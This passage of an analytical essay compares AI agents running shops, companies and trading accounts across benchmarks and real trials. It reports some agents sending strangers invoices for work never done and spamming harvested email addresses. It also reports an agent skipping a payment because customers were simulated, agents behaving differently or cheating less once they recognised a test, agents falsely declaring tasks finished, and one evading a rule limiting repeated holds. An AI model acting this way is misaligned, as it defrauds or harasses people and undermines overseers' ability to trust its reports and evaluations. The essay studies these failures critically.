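Starting conditions may matter too. An FM-Bench club begins with a full squad and a 38,000-seat stadium, whereas the CEO-Bench company has to spend money to find its first customer. FM-Bench also shows the agent its cash, wages and any active warnings at every decision point. But warnings alone don't prevent bankruptcy. Each turn, YC-Bench shows the agent an estimate of how long its money will last. In one run, Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it had a month left, but with six days left it accepted a task from a client whose tasks had always failed.

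The harness can also affect the results. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular programming harnesses, both agents took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. To separate these causes, an evaluator would have to change one rule at a time, such as the number of restarts or the delay before customers pay, and test the same models under each version.

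### A real shop in an office

Unlike the customers in these simulations, who mostly follow formulas, real customers can argue. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system, while staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

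The shop lost money. Its largest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many and sold them for less than it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some goods away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. It missed chances for easy profit, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

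Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. A simulation whose customers never ask for discounts would not reveal this weakness.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, described a better-run business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. Collecting payment first removes the delay that bankrupts a growing company like the one in the example above. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before making an offer.

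Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to know which change helped most.

The agents could still make dangerous commitments. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, a second agent acting as chief executive drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose, the shop would have owed the difference, with no upper limit. The agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In another test, at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its whole stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

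By June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thought the shop in Anthropic's office had little left to improve. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he told Fortune (2026). His company supplies the system, so his judgement is not independent. In September, a Slashdot headline described an AI-run shop in San Francisco as having no customers and losing money fast. Success at running a fridge in an office full of potential customers may be weak evidence that an agent can attract customers of its own.

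### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, required agents to think of a business and find customers for it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting. The agents were not allowed to sell by contacting strangers, had to deliver every product within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

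| Model | Sales | Revenue | Mean loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and together they lost $2,742 of their $15,000. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent the least.

Fable 5.2 was the only model that made steady sales, mostly of reports for building permits and programmes for funerals. Its businesses took in about 41 cents for every dollar they spent. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs and the same average sale, its five businesses would have come close to breaking even.

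None of the businesses went bankrupt, but the test was short. Fable 5.2's funeral-programme business lost half its money in 77 hours and at that rate would have run out in about three more days. But new companies often lose money before they earn any, as Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench did for its first month. So three days of losses can't show whether any of these businesses would eventually have made a profit.

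Although the model sold nothing here, an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, turned $500 into about $15,500 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard. But the simulated machine has customers from the day the agent stocks it, whereas a new website may have no visitors until its owner pays for advertisements, and most of those visitors leave without buying.

Real businesses also have to pay for the model itself. Andon Labs' figures leave out this cost, but Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) includes it. In that experiment, seven agents had $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real transactions. Running the models cost another $2,800, or about $400 per agent, which was more than each agent's starting money. One agent, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices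 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all.

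## Overtrading: when costs exceed the value of acting

An overtrading agent fails to earn back the costs of its bets or trades. A betting agent pays the bookmaker's margin on every bet, and a trading agent pays both when it buys and when it sells. The exchange or broker charges a fee, and the agent also pays the spread, which is the gap between the price for buyers and the slightly lower price for sellers. It loses more to slippage if the price moves against it while the market is filling its order.

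### What a trade has to earn

Suppose buying and selling each cost 0.05% of the position, so a round trip costs 0.1%. If the agent uses tenfold leverage, holding a position ten times as large as its capital, each round trip costs 1% of its capital. For an agent with no edge, gains and losses from price movements cancel out on average, so after 100 round trips it has an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its money left, and after 200 it has 13%. Without leverage, it would still have 90% on average after 100 round trips. A typical leveraged run ends below the average because leverage also makes the agent's stakes too large.

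An agent that can predict prices may still lose money. Suppose the price moves by m, up or down, while the agent holds its position, and the agent picks the right direction with probability p. If a round trip costs c, the average profit, as a share of the position, is

(2p − 1) m − c

The agent breaks even when p is (1 + c/m)/2. The size of the move, m, depends on how long the agent waits. If price changes are unpredictable, their typical size grows with the square root of time, so a price that typically moves 0.5% in an hour moves about 0.11% in three minutes and 2.4% in a day.

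| Holding time | Typical price move | How often the agent must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.11% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 60% |
| 1 day | 2.4% | 52% |

Leverage does not change the last column, because it multiplies the gain and the cost equally. If the agent is not right often enough, leverage only makes it lose its capital faster.

An agent can also lose the profit from good trades by adding bad ones. Suppose it sees 100 opportunities, and each trade costs 0.1%. Ten are worth 0.5% each before costs, and the other 90 are worth 0.02% each. Taking all of them earns 6.8% before costs but loses 3.2% after them. Taking only the best ten earns 4% after costs. Like the bets in the coin game, the 90 extra trades all had a positive expected return before costs, but each was expected to earn less than it cost.

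### Households that traded too much

People overtraded long before AI agents did. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households that held shares through a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while those that traded little earned 18.5% and the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, the two groups earned nearly the same, so the active households were not choosing much worse shares.

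Trading costs explain most of the 7.1-percentage-point gap between the two groups. The most active households replaced their whole portfolio more than two and a half times a year. Across all the households' trades, weighted by size, a round trip cost about 2.4%, with 1.4 points in commission and the rest in spread. At that rate, two and a half round trips cost about 6% a year.

Barber and Odean argue that investors trade because they are overconfident about how much they know. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, dispute this. In their model, rational households sometimes have to sell shares because their income falls, and they pay to do so. Households that traded more also earned lower net returns in this model, but it covered only exchanges between shares and bonds, not sales of one share to buy another. When Bonaparte and colleagues tried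 to match Barber and Odean's original figures, which include such switches, adding irrational households modestly improved the fit.

Whichever side is right about households, the rational explanation does not apply to AI agents in a trading contest. The agents have no rent to pay or salary to lose, so household finances cannot justify frequent trading if it lowers their profit.

### Alpha Arena's first season

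The best-known contest of this kind is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025 after about 17 days, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. These contracts follow the price of an asset and allow a trader to use leverage or bet on a fall. All the models received the same instructions and the same numerical market data, but no news.

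Nof1 asked each agent for a decision every two to three minutes, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 times over the season. The agent could open a position, close one or hold. Its only record of its earlier decisions was its current positions and their exit plans.

Four of the six models lost money. Two published sets of results agree about the winners but not about the size of the losses.

| Model | Profit or loss, Benzinga | Profit or loss, ForkLog |
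|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | +$2,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −$4,201 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | −$5,792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −$4,555 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −$5,874 |

The first column comes from Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* and the second from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which used balances shared by Nof1's founder. In both, GPT-5 came last, losing about 60%, and the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

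Benzinga also reports that Gemini made 238 trades and Claude only 38. Assuming a round trip cost 0.1% of the position, fees alone would have produced Gemini's loss if its average position was about three times its balance. For fees alone to have produced Claude's loss, its average position would have had to be ten to fourteen times its balance. Fees could therefore account for most of Gemini's loss, but Claude probably lost much of its money on bad bets.

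Fees take only a small part of the profit when a trader waits for a large price move. On 19 October, Claude had an account worth $10,259 and bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin. It decided to hold 443 times in a row over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached its target and the position closed automatically. At a fee of 0.05% per side, the trade would have cost about $68 and earned about $1,840 before costs. If Claude had sold after a rise of 0.1%, the fees would have used up the entire $67 gain.

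According to Nof1, trading costs dominated the results of the trial runs before the season because agents took "quick, tiny gains that fees erased". This remark describes an earlier version of the test, although Benzinga uses it to explain the season's losses. Before the season began, Nof1 changed the instructions to require a plan for closing each position, encourage fewer and larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie the size of a position to the agent's confidence.

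Requiring an exit plan and asking for fewer trades address overtrading directly, but leverage does not, because it multiplies the fees along with the gains. Tying size to confidence could also do harm, since Nof1 itself found that a model's stated confidence appeared unrelated to how well it traded. Qwen's was routinely the highest and GPT-5's the lowest. The changes may have reduced overtrading somewhat while increasing the risk of ruin.

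### The same contest with technology stocks

In a later season at the end of 2025, Nof1 switched to American technology stocks and ran four contests with eight models. Each model received $10,000 per contest and traded for two weeks. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor in 2026 reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

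The four contests had different instructions. Aigazine calls them New Baseline, Monk Mode, Situational Awareness and Max Leverage, names that appear to match Bloomberg's descriptions. In New Baseline, agents traded on a variety of signals. Agents in Monk Mode were told to act defensively, those in Situational Awareness saw how their rivals were doing, and those in Max Leverage had to use high leverage.

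In principle, these formats could show whether instructions change how often agents trade. If agents overtrade because nobody has asked them to be careful, Monk Mode should reduce trading. Max Leverage should also reduce it if agents take account of costs, since each leveraged trade uses up more of their capital. Showing agents their rivals' results could increase trading, because an agent that is behind may take more chances to catch up.

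The trade counts in the Bloomberg article are not enough to settle any of this, because both come from Situational Awareness. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of the season. Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, or about 100 a day. If each trade cost 0.1% and used a tenth of the account, 158 trades would cost less than 2% of the account and 1,418 would cost about 13%. Grok's success is consistent with trading less being better, but it is one result from one model, which may also have chosen better stocks.

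Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes, and buy and sell too often. "LLMs can't really make money by themselves," he said. Nof1 is building a product that helps people create trading agents, so it benefits if people believe that a model needs extra software. But other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two.

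### Benchmarks with low costs or none

Several benchmarks from 2025 gave more encouraging results, partly because they made trading cheap or free. In Chen, Yao and colleagues' *StockBench* (2025), agents started with $100,000 and made one decision a day on 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. Buying equal amounts of all 20 and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat that, returning 1.1% to 2.5%, while GPT-5 returned 0.3%. The abstract nevertheless describes most models as struggling to outperform the buy-and-hold strategy.

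StockBench charges no fees and has no spread or slippage, and its scoring ignores turnover, the share of the portfolio that an agent replaces over a given period. It is therefore hard to know how much of the lead would remain after realistic costs. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test on Chinese shares that charges 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell, gives an idea of how much an agent might trade. In the version designed to stop models from using remembered prices, GPT-5.5 had an annual turnover of 29.9 and a median return of −1.4%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 had a turnover of 33.7 and a median return of −4.1%.

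If a turnover of 30 means selling and replacing the whole portfolio 30 times, GPT-5.5 would spend about 6% of its capital a year on trading. The most active households spent about the same share in the 1990s. Each trade now costs less than a tenth as much, but the agent trades about twelve times as often. Over StockBench's four months, the same turnover and costs would take about 2% of capital, which would cancel nearly all of the best model's lead. Costs for large American stocks are usually lower than this, so some of the lead might remain.

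Agent Market Arena also leaves out costs. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four kinds of agent with five models each in August and September 2025. Each agent made one decision a day about Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The researchers conclude that agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but their results show this clearly only for BioMarin, whose shares fell.

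| Asset | Return from buying and holding | Agents that did better, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 |

The five that did better on ether were all versions of the same agent, which had identical results whichever model it used.

The scoring formula may have held the agents back. It multiplies the day's price change by 1 if the agent chose to buy, by −1 if it chose to sell and by 0 if it chose to hold. Qian and colleagues define holding as keeping the current position, but under this formula an agent that bought Tesla on Monday and held on Tuesday would earn nothing on Tuesday. It would have to choose "buy" every day to keep its position. The formula also lets an agent switch between betting on a rise and betting on a fall for free. If each switch cost 0.1%, switching every day would cost about 6% over the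 two months.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Trader* how often agents traded. Six models traded American technology stocks from 1 October to 7 November 2025, making a decision every hour. The trade counts appear to be averages per trading day.

| Model | Return | Average trades | Share of time without a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 3.5 | 25% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 8.4% | 3.1 | 28% |
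| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 6.0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 57% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.4% | 1.2 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | 3.8 | 43% |

A fund that tracks the same stocks returned 1.9%. The model that traded most beat it, while the two that traded least returned less. None of the six models matched the index in a similar test on Chinese shares, and only DeepSeek did in a two-week test on cryptocurrencies. These tests covered too few models over too short a time to show that trading more helps, but they don't support the idea that the most active agents always do worst.

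AI-Trader ran during the same weeks as Alpha Arena and shared some of its models. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena but came fifth of six on American stocks in AI-Trader. GPT-5 lost about 60% in Alpha Arena but made a small profit on those stocks. It lost 16% in AI-Trader's cryptocurrency test, close to the index's 14% loss. GPT-5 probably lost so much more in Alpha Arena partly because that competition encouraged leverage, though the periods and assets also differed.

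### How much of the loss is cost

The simplest way to measure the damage from costs is to recalculate an agent's profit from the same trades with the costs removed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for several hundred agents that people had set up on the researchers' own platform. The agents traded perpetual futures at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, they lost $217,000 with a fee of 0.055% per side. Without fees, the same trades would have lost $148,000.

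Fees therefore caused about a third of the loss. The agents would have lost money even if trading had been free, but fees increased their losses by about half, so Barton and colleagues' conclusion that fees do not explain the losses understates their effect. Trading costs would account for a larger share of the loss in a real market, because the simulated accounts paid no slippage.

Most of the remaining loss came from positions that were too large. The exchange forcibly closes a leveraged position when its losses nearly use up the money behind it. This happened to only 3.2% of positions, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of positions but had 62% of the forced closures. Trend-following agents with lower settings had none. Users chose the settings, so trading frequency itself may not have caused the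 closures, but overtrading and oversized bets did occur together.

Short trades did worse than long ones, as expected given trading costs. Positions held for less than an hour had a median return of −0.15%, and those held for more than a day had a median of +0.23%. But an agent may close a position early because it is already losing, so making every agent wait a day would not necessarily produce a median return of +0.23%. The agents typically held a position for about two hours, almost as long as the human traders with whom Barton and colleagues compared them, but only 15% of the agents made a profit over a week, while 53% of the human accounts did.

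Costs can also change which agent looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compares twelve trading policies on identical simulated prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders are filled. An agent that trades ten times as often pays about ten times as much in costs, so a benchmark that ignores costs favours the agents that trade most.

### Why agents trade so often

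Frequent prompting is one possible cause of overtrading. An agent prompted every few minutes may treat each prompt as a request to act, or may simply have a small chance of trading each time. If that chance is 1%, an agent prompted every three minutes makes about 82 trades in 17 days. If each trade costs 1% of its remaining capital, it has 44% left, before counting any gains or losses from the trades themselves. With a prompt every hour, it makes about four trades and keeps 96%.

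In an earlier test by Barton and colleagues, in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded highly speculative cryptocurrencies with real money. They received a prompt about every five minutes and traded on only 4% of these prompts, but still made about 86 trades each in three weeks. Each purchase or sale carried a 2.3% fee, and the median agent lost about half its money.

The schedule does not fully explain how often models trade, because models that receive the same prompts at the same intervals trade at very different rates. Gemini made six times as many trades as Claude in Alpha Arena's first season, and Qwen made nine times as many as Grok in the later one. Some models also keep holding when pushed to act. In a trial version of Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed no more than three holds in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included the fact that a fourth hold was not allowed. The model then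 used a different command to restate its plan and went back to holding.

An evaluator could measure the effect of the schedule by replaying the same prices to the same model with prompts every three minutes, every hour and every day. Stop-loss orders, which close a losing position automatically, would have to work the same way in all three versions so that fewer prompts did not also delay exits. The schedule is the main cause of the trading if the number of trades falls in proportion to the number of prompts, but if the number of trades hardly changes, the agent is responding to something in the market.

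There is good evidence that agents trade on signals with little predictive value. Agents on Barton and colleagues' platform were about two and a half times as likely to buy after a price rise of more than 0.75% in an hour as chance would predict. In the four hours before an agent opened a position, the price had moved an average of 1.4% in the direction of the trade. In the next four hours, it moved an average of 0.07% against the trade, which is statistically indistinguishable from no movement. The display also affected which assets agents chose. The platform listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, even though such a small difference in rank is almost useless for predicting prices.

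Agents may also fail to account for fees. They usually know about them, since Alpha Arena's instructions include the expected fees, and in the bitcoin trade described above, Claude gave low transaction costs as one reason to keep holding. Whether fees affect how often agents trade is less clear. On Barton and colleagues' two platforms, agents traded on about 4% of prompts when the fee was 2.3% and on about 6% when it was roughly a fortieth of that. This small difference suggests that agents give the fee little weight, but the two platforms used different models and traded different assets. The speculative cryptocurrencies traded at the higher fee also had much larger price swings, which can justify paying more per trade.

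A better test would change only the fee. Barton and colleagues could have run one when the fee on their second platform roughly tripled in June 2026 and later fell, but they accounted for the change only to put profits on a common basis. An agent that weighs costs should trade less when the fee rises. It should also trade more when an evaluator tells it that trading is free, so rerunning the test without costs shows more than recalculating the profit on old trades.

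Instructions can encourage trading. On the first platform, each user set a limit on how active the agent should be and could also write a strategy. Agents with the lowest activity setting traded on 1.5% of prompts, but on nearly 4% if the user's strategy was insistent. Asking for restraint seems to help. In a comparison of prompts, the one that urged restraint did better than the others, and prompts that led to less intervention generally scored higher. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional because they have had to withdraw similar claims before.

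An explicit option to hold may not prevent overtrading if the agent has to justify holding every time. An evaluator could compare a version in which the agent must choose between buying, selling and holding with one in which nothing happens unless the agent places an order. More trades in the first version would mean that asking for a decision was itself encouraging the agent to trade.

Frequent trading is correct for an agent that can predict prices well enough. A professional trading firm may make thousands of trades a day with a tiny profit on each. Such an agent's average gain per trade, before costs, would exceed the cost of trading, which was not true of Barton and colleagues' agents as a group. Some of their trades may still have been good despite the poor average, as in the example with 100 opportunities. If agents could tell which of their trades were least promising, an evaluator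 could remove those and see whether the profit rose. But Nof1's finding about confidence suggests that the agents' own ratings would be a poor guide.

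## Excessive caution and inactivity

Some agents overtrade, but others act too little. Inactivity is hard to interpret from a chart of the agent's balance, because a flat line has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have correctly found nothing worth doing, prefer safety to profit, have given up, or suspect that the situation is staged. An evaluator has to read the agent's notes and review its actions to tell these apart.

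| Kind of inaction | Sign in the record | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Justified restraint | The agent measures its edge, finds none and cuts its stakes | Evidence of a real edge |
| Preference for safety | The agent identifies good uses for its money but keeps the money in reserve | Protection against losses |
| Giving up | The agent stops working, or reports that it has finished, with money and time left | Possibly nothing, even a good opportunity |
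| Suspicion | The agent treats ordinary events as staged and holds back for that reason | A series of honest deals |

### Restraint without an edge

Restraint was most clearly justified in KellyBench, the football betting test, where a GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays.

The test scores agents on log wealth, which rewards an agent with no edge for betting as little as possible, because any stake without an edge lowers expected log wealth. Betting a penny on each of the 120 matchdays, the least the rules allow, loses about six pence on average, which lowers the logarithm of a £220 bankroll by 0.0003. An agent with no edge that makes 115 bets of 5% each typically loses 34% of its money, which lowers the logarithm by 0.42.

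Restraint can be right even when the agent is fairly confident. Suppose an agent believes it has a 3% edge at odds of 1.90 and makes 115 bets at the Kelly stake, 3.3% of its bankroll. If the edge is real, its bankroll typically grows by 6%. If the agent instead loses an average of 5% of each stake, its bankroll typically shrinks by 22%. Betting at this level raises expected log wealth only if the agent is more than about 81% sure of its edge. The agent can be less sure and still benefit from a smaller stake, but below 62.5% the average edge is negative and no stake is worthwhile.

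The right amount of restraint also depends on how much time is left. In CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, Chen and colleagues shortened the run from 500 days to 50 and told the agents the new end date. Every model they tested finished with less than the $1 million it started with. They conclude that models are weak at pursuing even a short-term goal, but investment in the company pays back slowly, and Claude Fable 5's best full-length run was also well below $1 million after 30 days. An agent that spent almost nothing might have beaten every model in the 50-day version, but over 500 days it would have given up millions.

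### Protecting cash in CEO-Bench

Chen and colleagues read the memos that three Claude models wrote to themselves during their best full-length runs. Opus 4.7 started cutting spending early and repeatedly chose to wait and protect its cash. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive after building a cushion. Fable 5 was still revising its plan near the end.

Opus 4.7 was cautious but still lost 93% of its money in its best run, which finished with about $71,000, and it went bankrupt in another of its three runs. Cutting development can save money at first but lose customers some weeks later.

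The memos do not prove that caution caused the poor result. An agent whose company is already failing has a good reason to cut costs, so the losses may have come first. Chen and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 concentrated its actions on fewer tools than the other two models. This fits the memos, but it could also be a result of the losses. The comparison covers only the run that ended best for each model, with one random seed.

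An agent can hold a large cash reserve without being too cautious. On day 469, Fable 5 held $12.59 million and wrote a program to forecast its cash under different rates of customer renewal. The company would gain about $9,000 if 85% of the customers due to renew that week did so, but would lose $129,000, even after emergency cuts, if only 40% did. With a month left, no ordinary investment was likely to add much to $12.59 million. By contrast, Opus 4.8 became passive with about half the simulation left, when new customers could still have brought in many times what they cost to acquire.

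### Idle cash in FM-Bench

In FM-Bench, an agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years. Wang and colleagues measured caution by dividing each club's cash at the end of every season by its net worth. Across 15 models, those with a higher ratio tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.50. The correlation was negative in all three simulated worlds, at −0.74, −0.60 and −0.34.

The ratio averaged 80% for the winner, Claude Fable 5, and 196% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last. It can exceed 100% because cash above three times the annual wage bill counts toward net worth at only 30% of its value.

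That discount is one reason to doubt that the correlation measures the damage from caution. Holding 100 million credits more in cash above the limit adds 30 million to net worth, while 100 million credits' worth of players adds 80 million. If a club's growth in value consisted entirely of cash above the limit, the discount would lower its score by about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8, with a ratio of 134%, finished 16 points behind the winner. The scoring rule alone could therefore produce much of a gap that size, even if the idle money had not hurt the team's results on the pitch.

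The ratio also falls when a club's players become more valuable, because their value is part of net worth. A manager who chooses players well would have a lower ratio and a higher score without being any bolder.

The correlation is also weak. With 15 models, a rank correlation of −0.50 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also depends a good deal on Haiku 4.5, which had both the most idle cash and the lowest score, and leaving that model out reduces the correlation to about −0.38. There are exceptions to Wang and colleagues' statement that the lowest-ranked models hold the most idle cash. GLM-5.2 came sixth with a ratio of 135%, and Gemini 3 Flash came tenth with one of the lowest ratios, 46%.

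The case of Opus 4.8 is more convincing evidence than the correlation. Wang and colleagues read its notes from the league in which all the models competed. In year 10, Opus 4.8 wrote that it should spend idle cash on good players. In year 19, it wrote that the score discounted its reserves and that it should turn them into young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits in idle reserves and came twelfth of sixteen. Its notes correctly described how the score treated reserves, so a misunderstanding of the score cannot explain why it kept them.

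It is less certain that this was caution. A manager who mainly wanted safety would renew players' contracts early to avoid the risk of losing them for nothing. In the single-model runs, Opus 4.8 typically opened negotiations 10 months before a contract expired, and in 20% of cases it waited until the last six months. The winner typically opened them 18 months before expiry and waited until the last six months in only 4% of cases. Opus 4.8 may therefore have neglected decisions that had no immediate deadline, and its cash may have accumulated for the same reason.

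Counting an agent's actions would not show whether it is too cautious. In the shared league, Fable 5 took half as many actions as Gemini 3 Flash and made 91 transfer offers, compared with Gemini's 452, but still won comfortably. A program that never acted averaged −0.9 points, and one that acted at random averaged −17.2. Every model did far better than both.

An evaluator could test whether idle cash lowers the score by giving the same model a tool that automatically invests cash above a limit, and comparing its runs with and without the tool. Scoring both sets of runs with and without the discount would separate the tool's effect on the club from the effect of the scoring formula.

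### Claude Fable 5.2 suspects a test

In November 2026, Andon Labs described a model that held back for a different reason. According to a summary of the company's post by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test. It recalled from the paper on the original version that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It took customers' complaints for test questions and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real.

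Some of this was correct, because Andon Labs did build in dishonest suppliers, sudden closures and refund requests. An agent that expected none of these would soon lose money. But Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more for the same goods.

A small first order is a sensible way to test a new supplier, but continuing to place small orders at a higher price makes sense only if large orders are very risky. Suppose a can costs $1.00 in a large order and $1.40 in a small one, and small orders always arrive. If large orders fail to arrive with probability d, each can that arrives costs 1/(1 − d) dollars on average, which is less than $1.40 unless d is above about 29%. Early in the year, when one order can use up most of the cash, an agent might pay the higher price to avoid even a smaller risk. After several successful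 deliveries and with thousands of dollars in the bank, it has little reason to keep paying that price.

Fable 5.2 finished twelfth with $9,628, while the new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had $16,484. Higher purchase prices could explain much of the difference. For a hypothetical soda that sells six cans a day at $2, paying $1.40 per can instead of $1.00 cuts daily profit from $6.00 to $3.60. Even if the agent raised its price to the most profitable level, about $2.37, it would earn only $4.20 a day. But the higher purchase prices had at least two causes, and one of them, weak bargaining, may reflect a lack of skill rather than caution. The model also had trouble keeping track of earlier information. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to risk aversion.

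Fable 5.2 made 19 times its starting money, slightly more than the $9,235 average that Andon Labs reported for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Recognising a simulation does not always make an agent cautious. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show that the earlier Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. It acted on the basis that nobody real would suffer, whereas the other model held back because the situation might be a trap.

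Adding one sentence to a prompt can help measure how suspicion of being tested affects an agent's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers cheating on one task, not caution in business. The same method would suit the vending machine task. If suspicion causes the small orders, telling the agent that it is in a test should change their size.

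*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released together with Fable 5.2. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

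### Agents that slept

Other agents stopped working for long periods. In the 72-hour business experiment by Bottleneck Labs, almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the experiment.

While awake, the agents made about 27,000 tool calls in total, or nearly 3,900 each, and sent 2,797 emails, but they reached 11 genuine visitors and no paying customers. Waiting can be reasonable after sending emails, since people take hours or days to reply. An agent with a good reason to wait should know what it is waiting for, check for it on waking and have something else to try if it has not come. An agent that only sets another timer has probably given up.

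These agents were not cautious either. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them so many advertisements that one recipient started a public thread to complain. When Grok reached its email limit, it sent invoices instead, as Qwen 3.8 did. An evaluator who measured caution by idle hours would have misjudged both agents.

The final balance would be even more misleading. The seven agents spent an average of about $51 each and earned nothing from customers, so an agent that did nothing for all 72 hours would have finished ahead of the average. The same problem affects Andon Labs' test with real companies, in which GPT-6.2 Astra came first without making a sale. One of its five businesses lost $18 and another $30, while Fable 5.2's Rescheck Desk made four sales and lost $134. From the balance alone, a reader can't tell whether an agent with a small loss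 tried an advertisement, saw poor results and sensibly stopped, or barely tried.

Giving up is easier to recognise when the agent announces it. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that closed its vending business still had 95% of its money, and one Kimi K2.5 agent declared 39 times that it had finished a betting season that was still going on. Neither agent was weighing risk against return, so lowering the risk would not have got them working again, but telling them more clearly that the task was unfinished might have.

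### Whether answers about risk predict behaviour

An evaluator could try to measure a model's attitude to risk directly, without having it run a business for a year. Economists often measure this attitude in people by offering a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. Suppose the gamble leaves a person with either $200 or $50 in total, with equal chances. From the sure sum that the person considers just as good, the evaluator can calculate their aversion to risk, the parameter β, and predict how much they should stake on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

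| Risk aversion β | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Predicted stake on the 60% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $125 | 100% |
| 0.5 | $112.50 | 38% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $100 | 20% |
| 2 | $80 | 10% |
| 4 | $63 | 5% |

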